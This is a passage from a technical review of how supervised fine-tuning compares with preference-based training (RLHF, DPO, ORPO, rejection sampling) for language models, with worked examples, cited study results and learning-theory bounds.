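These results are weaker than they look, because the researchers picked the best of 35 runs by its score on the same benchmarks. If the weights made no difference, any particular setting would have about a 65% chance of never ranking first in 15 comparisons. On single benchmarks, the best prompt weight was zero in 32 of 75 cases, compared with about 11 expected by chance, since only 5 of the 35 settings have a prompt weight of zero. The researchers stress the other 43 cases, where the best weight was above zero. Six of the 15 average gains exceed 10%, which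 is probably too much for luck alone, but the experiment doesn't show that ignoring the prompt tokens is generally a mistake.

The finding on robustness is more convincing because the trend holds across settings. The researchers measured how much a model's behaviour changes when a prompt is misspelled, reworded or reformatted without changing its meaning. Lower response weights consistently made models less sensitive to such changes. Tuning with the usual loss made Llama-3-8B more sensitive than before on all three datasets. Some of the benefit also lasted through later training. After DPO, models tuned with the best weights in the SFT stage ended up 2.44% ahead of models tuned with the usual loss.

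Setting λ_r = 0 does the opposite of response tuning and trains the model only on prompts. On the largest dataset, this improved on the base model in every benchmark except AlpacaEval, which scores conversational responses. On the two smaller datasets, the gains were mostly on IFEval, which measures whether a response obeys explicit constraints. Training on prompts or responses alone can thus make a base model follow instructions better, but models trained only on prompts don't learn to write the kind of response that judges like.

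### For and against the superficial alignment hypothesis

The evidence from LIMA and response tuning relies heavily on judges' preferences, and Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, give a good reason to distrust these. They tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and, separately, on 1,000 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA-tuned model got 14.7% right and the maths-tuned model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it put a fluent assistant's manner ahead of the right answer, preferring the LIMA-tuned model's responses 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned model's 0.24%.

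The same researchers varied the amount of training data. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of about 7,500. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze every layer of a base model except the last, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and trained that layer to match the outputs of an aligned version of the model. This can change the model's choice of words but not how it processes the text. On Llama 2, it fully reproduced the aligned model's scores for safety and toxicity, and on average 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain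 in maths. The first ten or so tokens of a response, where the base and aligned models differed most, were almost entirely superficial in this sense. In one example, the base model with the retrained layer laid out a shopping problem step by step just as the aligned model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the aligned model got the correct $694. Llama 2's chat models were also trained on human feedback, so the figures cover alignment as a whole, not just SFT.

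The best recent case for the hypothesis comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how much information one must add to a pretrained model before it performs a task well:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, all compressed. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers search for short ones, which gives an upper bound on its length. Their pretrained models, taken from before mid-training, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A model can hardly learn arithmetic from so few bytes, so the ability must already have been in the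 weights. The researchers also found that retraining only the last layer is an inefficient way to elicit ability, so Chen, Perin and colleagues may have classed too much as deep.

However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend a weaker claim than LIMA's. Their definition requires only that some short program reach a high score, without specifying how high. The same model reached 78.4% with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The best score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4% with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, compared with 82.8% after full post-training, though the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. So a few hundred bytes can bring out a great deal of ability, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue, and further training adds more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found.

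SFT can also teach the wrong content. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) planted realistic errors in GSM8K solutions and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on them. When every solution was corrupt, the model solved an average of 13.8% of problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 43.6% after training on clean solutions. If SFT taught only form, the errors should have done little harm. Reinforcement learning on checked answers then brought the models back to about 60% whatever the corruption. It reached 69.3% after SFT on eight three-line examples with nonsense sums such as 655 + 115 = 26, and only 35.0% without SFT. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.9%, so one shouldn't read much into the higher score with nonsense sums. But when a later stage trains the model on its own samples, the form of the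 SFT examples seems to matter most. The researchers tested only one small model and one dataset.

### Relevance without ranking

These experiments suggest that SFT mainly shifts a model towards a certain style and region of responses, and can do so with little effect on how the model ranks responses it could already give. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in 95 models in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They turned each multiple-choice question into a set of statements, one for each option, and checked whether a model gave the true statement the highest probability. Instruction tuning had little effect on how often models did this, but it greatly improved their accuracy when a prompt listed the options and asked for the answer.

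To judge several responses together, a model must be able to order candidates that are all relevant. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model gives more probability to the response people preferred than to the one they rejected. Its figures for Llama-2-7B and its fine-tuned version Tülu 2 are below the relevance test from Hewitt and colleagues, who tuned the same base model on LIMA.

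| The two responses | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Own response, response to another instruction | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| Preferred and rejected, Anthropic's helpfulness data | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| Preferred and rejected, AlpacaFarm | 53.0% | 53.2% |

The last two rows use the average probability per token, because preferred responses tend to be longer and a longer response has a lower total probability. Using total probability, the model does worse than chance both before and after SFT. On one synthetic dataset, the base model already ranked 93.6% of pairs correctly, and SFT hardly changed that either. Chen, Malladi and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on the preferred responses and found no significant improvement in ranking.

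A simplified model of tuning shows how this can happen. Let R be the set of texts that count as proper responses to a prompt x, and suppose that tuning moves all the probability into R without favouring any part of it. Then for every response y in R,

p_tuned(y | x) = p_base(y | x) / p_base(R | x)

The divisor is the same for every response, so the ratio between any two of them doesn't change. Real SFT doesn't preserve these ratios exactly, because it also favours responses that resemble the demonstrations. Suppose the base model gave the four candidates A to D from the earlier example probabilities of 0.002, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001, with the other 99% going to text that doesn't answer the prompt. Tuning that preserves the ratios multiplies each by 100, which gives the 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 in the table. The model now answers every time, but it is still twice as likely to give B as the better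 response A.

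## Why a loss on single responses cannot express a comparison

Fine-tuning the model in the four-candidate example further on A, to make it favour A over B, does make A more probable. But the SFT loss depends only on A's probability, so it does not measure how B, C and D compare with one another.

### One training step on the best candidate

Suppose the model holds a score z for each candidate and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which language models use to choose among tokens:

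p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

With A as the target, the loss is −log p(A). Its derivative with respect to each score is the candidate's probability minus its target value, which is 1 for A and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves the scores the opposite way, so one step changes them in proportion to

(1 − 0.2, 0 − 0.4, 0 − 0.3, 0 − 0.1) = (+0.8, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1)

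The step lowers the score of B, the second-best candidate, the most and that of D, the worst, the least. The size of each drop depends on how probable the model already made the response, not on its quality. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Candidate | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.26 |
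| C | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The model now ranks all four responses correctly, but the training step produced only part of that ranking. It moved A above B and C because A was the target. B, C and D were already in the right order, and the step brought them closer together. B was four times as probable as D and is now about three times as probable. If we continue in small steps until A's probability reaches 0.99, B will be only about 1.5 times as probable as D.

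Suppose the model had started with the probabilities of B and D exchanged, so that the worst response had 0.4 and the second-best 0.1. The same step would leave D at 0.26 and B at 0.09, and the loss would fall from 1.61 to 0.84, as before. The two models have the same loss even though the first ranks the three losers correctly and the second ranks them in reverse. A ranking loss has terms that would differ between the two models.

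The SFT loss fits the model to the distribution of the demonstrations, so SFT could teach the full order if the data contained many responses to the same prompt and the better ones appeared more often. A dataset with one response per prompt has no relative frequencies from which the model could learn that order.

### Similar responses rise together

A real model has no separate score for each response, and different responses share tokens. Suppose A and D begin with one word, and B and C begin with another. The model gives the first word of A and D a probability of 0.3, and after that word it continues to A two-thirds of the time.

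Training on A, the best response, with one step of size 1 at each position raises the probability of the first word it shares with D from 0.3 to 0.63. The probability of then continuing to A rises from 0.67 to 0.80, and that of continuing to D falls from 0.33 to 0.20. But the first word is now so much more likely that the overall probability of D, the worst response, still rises from 0.10 to 0.13, while that of B falls from 0.40 to 0.21.

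Responses with no words in common can affect each other too, because the same weights produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one training step into three factors:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −η × J × K × G

η is the learning rate, and G is the probability-minus-target vector from the example above. J depends only on the model's current predictions for the text whose probabilities we are tracking. K measures how similarly the network handles that text and the text it was trained on. The larger K is, the more the tracked text's probabilities move along with those of the trained text.

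Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also makes it more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9 that looks similar. In a language model, training on one response makes that response much more likely and similar responses slightly more likely. They hypothesize that this explains one type of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training response to another.

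K measures similarity as the network represents it, which needn't follow quality. A fluent wrong answer may well be closer to the target than a clumsy right one.

### How much of a ranking one target carries

Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, and A comes top in six of them. All six produce the same SFT example, the prompt paired with A. If all 24 rankings are equally likely, the full ranking carries log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information, while the identity of the winner carries log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The remaining 2.6 bits, which give the order of B, C and D, are missing from the training data. The missing share grows with the number of candidates. With nine, the identity of the winner carries 3.2 of the 18.5 bits.

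Even the 2 bits are available only to someone who can see which candidates A beat, and the SFT example omits those candidates. The example is the same whether A narrowly beat three excellent responses or was the least bad of four.

This count covers one prompt, whereas a model learns from thousands. If the winners are usually brief and accurate, the model can learn from them alone that responses should be brief and accurate, which is why SFT on well-chosen responses works as well as it does. But SFT trains the model only on winners, so it provides no information about what separates them from losers. If winners and losers are equally polite, SFT will teach politeness along with whatever decided the comparisons, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two.

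### Wrong answers that SFT leaves in place

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested whether training on right answers teaches a model to distinguish them from plausible wrong ones. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset, each paired with its correct answer. One question is which substance is a compound; the right answer is table salt, and one wrong option is salt water. At test time, they took the option with the highest likelihood per character as the model's choice.

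SFT raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. It made the correct answers more probable and unrelated text less probable, but it barely lowered the likelihood of the plausible wrong answers. According to the four-candidate calculation, the most probable competitor should have lost the most probability, so the wrong answers' similarity to the correct ones probably kept their likelihood from falling further.

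Hamdan and Yuret then trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers, using the same loss. They scored each option by subtracting its log-likelihood under the second copy from its log-likelihood under the first. They call the combination Likra, for likelihood ratio. It gave these results on ARC:

| Starting model | No further training | SFT on right answers | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
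| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

Most of the gain came from going from 64 wrong answers to 128, which added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Training on right answers was almost unnecessary, since subtracting the second copy's score from the untuned model's worked about as well. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge to answer and that the wrong answers brought it out, since a few hundred examples can hardly teach much science.

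Wrong options from the same question helped most, but even endings from HellaSwag, the test of choosing a likely continuation, brought accuracy to about 70% when used as "answers" to the science questions. Since those endings can't have taught the model which scientific claims are false, a more likely reason is that some options are more probable as text, whatever the question, and subtracting a second model's score cancels much of this advantage.

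The method also raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag itself from 83.2% to 96.3%. This is weaker evidence about knowledge, because a language model wrote that test's wrong endings and the second copy could have learned to recognise machine-written text. All the tests were multiple choice, because Likra can't easily generate responses. Both copies used the ordinary loss on single responses, and the comparison came from having examples labelled as wrong and from subtracting one copy's score from the other's.

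In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) saw something similar with open-ended responses. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's preference data, and tracked the probability of the rejected ones. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both rose, and the rejected responses sometimes became more probable than the chosen ones.

Their explanation is that cross-entropy has no direct penalty for tokens outside the target. The softmax does lower competing tokens indirectly, as it lowered B, C and D above, but the loss gives rejected responses no special treatment. A model learning to converse should make both chosen and rejected responses more probable, because they are replies in the same conversations. The failure is that the gap between them didn't grow, which fits the finding in the previous section that SFT barely changed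 how often a model ranks such pairs correctly.

Hong and colleagues then added a term to the loss that compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds of y are p(y|x)/(1 − p(y|x)) and p is averaged over tokens:

L = L_SFT − λ × log σ(log [odds(chosen)/odds(rejected)])

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the new term. With the same model and data and λ = 1, the probability of the chosen responses rose about as much as before, while that of the rejected ones fell. The model was evidently able to separate the two once the loss included the new term.

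### InstructGPT

OpenAI had already built a training process around this difference. It trained InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, first on demonstrations and then on comparisons, and many developers followed the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and the labellers wrote the rest.

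For the SFT stage, labellers demonstrated good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. For the next stage, which used 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the models' own responses to each prompt. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r(x, y). For each prompt, the loss is

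L_RM = −(the mean, over pairs, of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)))

where y_w is the response that the labeller ranked higher and y_l the other. If both get the same score, the pair costs 0.69. If the better one scores 2 points higher, the cost falls to 0.13. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, since only differences count.

The comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, because each response is compared with all the others. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step stopped the overfitting and took less computation, because the model processed each response only once.

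In the last stage, the model wrote its own responses to 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted it to earn higher scores. To keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting from the SFT model:

r(x, y) − β × log [p_RL(y|x) / p_SFT(y|x)]

This training made the model worse at some standard language tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of the original pretraining objective reversed most of the decline, and the final InstructGPT models were trained this way.

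Labellers judged the results on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They liked the models trained on comparisons best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the SFT model of the same size in about 73% of comparisons and plain GPT-3 in 85%. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

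The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, using about a million examples from each. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Much of that difference probably comes from the tasks, since classification and question answering make up a large part of the public datasets but only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57% of customer requests.

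The researchers trained the SFT model for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. Its loss on held-out demonstrations started to get worse after the first pass, which is normally a reason to stop training. But the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings kept improving with more passes, so the researchers chose the final SFT model by its reward score instead.

The four-candidate example shows how this can happen. Suppose a labeller's held-out demonstration is B. The training step on A raises the loss on B from 0.92 to 1.34, so the model looks worse even though its chance of giving the best response has more than doubled. The loss measures how well the model predicts one person's wording, while a rating applies to the response the model gives. Zhou and colleagues later found the same mismatch with LIMA.

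InstructGPT doesn't prove that comparisons are a better use of effort than demonstrations. The later stages were added to SFT and used more than twice as many labelled prompts. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), while the full InstructGPT run took 60. Both figures are small next to the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The study also didn't test how far SFT could get with more or better-chosen demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers could try simply imitating a subset of the comparison data.

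### Fine-tuning on the winners

Rejection sampling is the best reply to the argument so far, because it does bring preferences into SFT. A developer samples several responses, has a person or reward model pick the best, and runs SFT on it. The comparison happens before training, and the loss only trains the model to reproduce the chosen response.

Suppose the four-candidate model repeatedly produces two responses and we keep the better one each time. If SFT fits these winners perfectly, the model changes as follows.

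| Candidate | Original model | After SFT on winners |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Unlike training on A alone, training on the winners of many different pairs affects the other responses according to their quality, because a better response wins a larger share of its comparisons. D nearly disappears, C falls by half, and B becomes more probable. But B was so common to begin with that it still comes up more often than A.

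The new probabilities follow a simple rule. Let w(y) be the chance that y beats a fresh sample from the original model, counting a tie as half a win. Then

p_new(y) = 2 × p(y) × w(y)

and the new model's win rate against the original is

1/2 + 2 × (the variance of w(y) over the original model's samples)

In the example, w is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.05 for D. The variance of w is 0.075, so the new model wins 65% of the time. If the original model's samples were all equally good, the variance would be zero and SFT on the winners would not improve the model.

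Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove a win-rate result for this procedure that also covers judges whose preferences are not deterministic. They recommend making the samples more diverse before running SFT on the winners. They also identify two properties that the procedure lacks: a lower loss should mean a higher win rate, and the best solution should be able to reach the highest possible win rate. In the example, a model that always gave A would win 90% of the time, but its loss on the winners would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to B, C and D, which all sometimes win. Moving from that model to the 65% model improves the loss but lowers the win rate.

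These are properties of the objective, and a better objective doesn't guarantee a better model. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods which optimise the win rate directly did worse in practice than theory would suggest, because their objectives are hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice among these objectives did.

Repeating the selection makes up for part of the shortfall. If the model from the table produces new pairs and trains on the new winners, A rises from 0.36 to 0.59 after the second round and to 0.83 after the third. If the model fits the winners perfectly each time, three rounds with two samples give the same result as one round with eight.

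Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, put this into practice. In each round, the model produces K responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the highest-scoring one for each prompt, and the researchers fine-tune the model on these. They used LLaMA-7B and Anthropic's preference data, and ran ordinary SFT on the chosen responses in that data before the first round. The table shows the average reward on held-out prompts, with K = 32 for RAFT.

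| Responses | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Rejected responses in the dataset | 0.156 |
| Chosen responses in the dataset | 1.873 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 |
| After SFT on the chosen responses | 0.772 |
| After SFT, then PPO | 2.077 |
| After SFT, then RAFT | 2.294 |

SFT on a fixed set of chosen responses helped a lot, but the model's responses still fell well short of the ones it was trained to copy. With repeated selection from the model's own samples, its responses surpassed them. So how a developer selects the targets can matter at least as much as whether the later stage uses reinforcement learning.

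The reward model that picked the responses also scored them, and it matched human preferences in only about 75% of held-out comparisons, so its scores overstate how well both PPO and RAFT did. Human judgments are a better test. On 100 prompts, judges preferred RAFT's response 66 times and that of the PPO model in the table 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a PPO model with a weaker penalty for drifting, the result was closer, at 44 to 32. The comparison wasn't quite even, because memory limits meant that PPO trained only a small set of added weights while RAFT updated the whole model.

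Sampling more responses brought diminishing returns. At a slightly lower temperature, the final reward was 2.18 with K = 8 responses, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Dong and colleagues show that the advantage of the best of K responses over an average one grows no faster than the square root of log K, so they prefer several rounds to one very large sample.

Selecting the best of 32 responses keeps the winner's text and, over many prompts, the features that winners share. It discards the other 31 responses, their order, and how far ahead the winner scored. The choice of winner contains 5 of the roughly 118 bits in a full ranking. Discarding the margin has the advantage that the method doesn't depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, but it also means that the best of 32 poor responses becomes a target like any other.

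Fan, Hong and colleagues point out in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* that cross-entropy gives every example equal weight. Their alternative loss rewards the model for giving a response more probability per token than several already aligned models do. Examples to which those models assign low probability count for less. The new loss improved average benchmark scores by 0.2 to 2.2 points over ordinary SFT, with the largest gains on the dataset where the aligned models' scores varied most. It uses the same formula as a loss for comparing two responses, but it compares different models' probabilities for a single response. It can therefore reduce the influence of a bad example without showing the model a better or worse response.

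### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preferences

Whether comparisons are worth paying for depends on what the same money would buy in demonstrations. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) compared the two in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They split budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO, which followed SFT. The share given to SFT was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The four tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following explicit instructions and grade-school maths.

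With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, the best share of preference data grew, often to about three quarters. How the examples were divided could matter more than how many there were. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

Skipping SFT hurt results, most clearly in maths. The untuned model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase. The researchers read 50 responses and found that DPO on 10,000 pairs produced some step-by-step reasoning, but not in the required format and with little gain in accuracy. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results on the GSM8K maths test by 15 to 20%. DPO penalises a model for moving away from its reference model, here the untuned one, which discourages a change as large as learning to write out solutions.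 Weakening the penalty helped slightly. This is consistent with the view that SFT gets a model to produce roughly the right kind of response, which training on comparisons can then improve.

These results are based on equal costs for a demonstration and a preference pair. When GPT-4o produced the data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. Published prices for human work are closer together, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and about $0.67 for a preference. At most of these prices, Raghavendra and colleagues still recommend a small amount of SFT followed by mostly preference data. SFT should get the larger share only when the budget is small or demonstrations are much cheaper than preferences.

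The evidence covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and preference data collected in advance. GPT-4o judged two of the tasks. In maths, even the best division was only modestly better than SFT alone, which is plausible because a correct worked solution already contains most of what the model needs.

Developers who use both losses also have to prevent training on one from undoing training on the other. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, ran DPO first and SFT second, as happens when someone fine-tunes a preference-trained model, and found that the DPO loss rose again during SFT. They prove that for some pairs of datasets this leaves the model short of the best achievable compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts. Their proof uses a softmax over responses, as in the four-candidate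 example, but lets different responses share features.

Part of the conflict comes from the data, because the two stages used different prompts and responses. As a remedy, Fernando and colleagues propose alternating between the two, choosing at random before each step whether to train on a demonstration or a preference pair. On Llama 3 8B, their alternating methods scored up to 3% higher on the MMLU exam questions than running one stage after the other, and improved the win rate on preference data by up to 31%, with almost no extra computation.

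## Learning from demonstrations when many answers are right

For many tasks, any correct response will do. A theorem can have many proofs, for example, and a specification many working programs. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether SFT on correct answers is enough for such tasks depends on whether the simple part of the task is the demonstrator's behaviour or the rule for correctness.

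### Matching a demonstrator and being right

In this setting, each question has a set of correct answers, which may be enormous. A demonstrator answers each training question with one answer from the set. The learner sees only that answer and gets no feedback on its own answers. On new questions, it succeeds if it gives any correct answer.

SFT's loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers, which is harder than giving one right answer. Joshi and colleagues show how much harder this can be with a task in which every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and both are always right. A learner with no data answers every question correctly. But the demonstrator may always answer 0 to some questions and 1 to others, in no particular pattern. If there are twice as many questions as demonstrations, at least half the questions never appear in training,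 and on those the learner can only guess which answer the demonstrator would give.

By this standard, a model that always answers 7 when asked for a random digit incurs no loss. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and argue that even where the distribution of answers matters, a model should give a fuller answer that reflects its uncertainty rather than imitate some population. Their theory therefore covers correctness but not variety or balance.

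Guaranteeing anything about new questions requires assuming something about the task, and Joshi and colleagues compare two assumptions. They use "policy" to mean a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, so a language model is a policy.

- **Demonstrator assumption:** the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, small class Π.
- **Reward assumption:** the rule that decides which answers are correct belongs to a known, small class R. The demonstrator can choose among the correct answers in any way.

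For maths homework, the demonstrator assumption requires a model of how particular students write their solutions, while the reward assumption requires only a model of what makes a solution correct.

Under the demonstrator assumption, maximum likelihood works well. This method picks the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, which is the same as minimising the SFT loss. If the demonstrations are always correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new questions is at most

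6 × log(2|Π|/δ) / m

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and m the number of demonstrations.

The reward assumption is weaker than assuming a small class of demonstrators. Any small class of demonstrators gives an equally small class of rules, because for each demonstrator we can define a rule that counts every answer they might give as correct. But a small class of rules can allow a huge number of demonstrators. Suppose each of 100 questions has ten correct answers, and the demonstrator picks evenly from some nonempty subset of them. There are 1,023 possible subsets per question, so a single rule for correctness allows about 10³⁰¹ different demonstrators.

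### Two cases where maximum likelihood fails

In the simplest failure, the possible answers are again 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules. Under the strict rule only 0 is correct, and under the lenient rule both answers are. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0, which fits both rules.

Suppose we maximise likelihood over all policies that obey either rule. The best policies answer 0 to every question in the training data. The likelihood doesn't depend on their answers to other questions, so a policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others scores just as well. If nearly all the test questions are new, this policy is nearly always wrong, however many demonstrations it has fitted.

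The example shows only that maximum likelihood permits this failure. A policy that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood. A real network also can't treat each question separately, because the same weights produce all its answers. After thousands of training questions with the answer 0, it would very probably answer 0 to the next one.

One remedy is to allow only one policy per rule, which chooses with equal probability among the answers the rule counts as correct. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail too. Suppose there is one question, and the demonstrator always answers Y.

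| Rule | Correct answers | Probability its policy gives Y |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Y and nine others | 1/10 |
| Broad (the true rule) | Y and ten different others | 1/11 |

The narrow rule's policy gives each demonstration a slightly higher probability than the other rule's policy does. After 50 demonstrations its likelihood is about 117 times as high, so maximum likelihood selects it. But the two rules share only the answer Y, so this policy is right just 10% of the time. More demonstrations only increase the likelihood ratio in favor of the wrong policy. If the rules had 100 and 101 correct answers instead of 10 and 11, the policy would be right 1% of the time.

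Repeated sampling would help here, since a user who draws 20 answers from the narrow policy gets Y at least once with probability 0.88. Joshi and colleagues prove more generally that, given enough data, the chosen policy gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on most questions, where κ is the largest number of correct answers that any rule allows. For essays or proofs, κ is so large that this guarantee is of little use.

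Maximum likelihood fails in this example only because neither policy can represent a demonstrator who always says Y. A language model could put all its probability on Y and be right every time, so it would fail in the same way only if it couldn't match its demonstrators. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this may happen with the models and amounts of data that developers use, but they don't test it.

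### A learner that hedges between rules

Their own learner works with the rules directly. It gives every rule in R a weight of 1, then does the following for each training question:

1. Answer with the response that the largest total weight of rules counts as correct.
2. Look at the demonstration, and set the weight of every rule that counts it as wrong to zero.
3. Double the weight of each remaining rule under which the learner's own answer was wrong.

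The learner isn't told whether its answer was wrong, so it doubles those weights as a precaution. Rules it has failed to satisfy then count for more next time. In both cases above, the learner is right from the start, because 0 and Y are correct under both candidate rules.

The proof that this works is short. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstration. Rules of the former kind drop to zero and rules of the latter kind double, so the total weight never grows. The true rule never drops to zero, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|. Therefore

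M ≤ log₂|R|

With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers. Joshi and colleagues construct classes of this size for which a plain majority vote among the rules that fit the data so far makes at least 511 mistakes.

To turn this into a model for new questions, they run the learner once through the m demonstrations, save its state at each step, and answer each new question from a randomly chosen saved state. If the demonstrations are always correct, the error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

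[16 × log₂|R| + 12 × log₂(2/δ)] / m

With a million rules and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 38,000 demonstrations to reach an error rate of 1%, regardless of how many correct answers each question has. It also works under the demonstrator assumption, using a class of rules built from Π. So when demonstrations are correct, it succeeds wherever maximum likelihood has a guarantee, and in some cases where maximum likelihood fails.

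But the guarantee is of little use at the scale of real networks. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating R as all possible settings of a reward model's weights, which makes log₂|R| about 32 times the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula allows an error rate of 100% until there are more than 500 billion demonstrations. The guarantee for maximum likelihood is also uninformative for a policy of that size. Yet LIMA became a passable assistant after training on 1,000 examples, so such worst-case counts leave out most of what makes SFT work.

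Their main omission is pretraining. The 4,358-bit program mentioned earlier was enough to bring out Olmo 3's ability at grade-school maths. If someone could specify a rule for correctness in as few bits by building on a pretrained model, the formula would give an error rate of 10% with about 700,000 demonstrations. That is still far more than LIMA used, but no longer absurd. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to build such a class of rules from a pretrained model, and how much the model's knowledge matters. They also have no practical version of the learner, because a direct implementation stores a separate weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

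### What one correct answer doesn't reveal

The guarantee also requires a finite class of rules. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that, for infinite classes, demonstrations can be much less informative than feedback on whether an answer is right.

In one of their examples, the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. Under the first rule, 2 and 3 are correct for every question and 1 never is. Under every other rule, 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. The demonstrator never gives 1, so the training data contain only 2s and 3s whichever rule is true. A learner that answers 1 will always be wrong if the first rule is true, and one that answers 2 or 3 will often be wrong on new questions if another rule is true. With infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough to determine whether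 the first rule is true. But a learner that can ask once whether 1 is correct needs no further data, because it can then always answer 1 if it is and 2 if it isn't.

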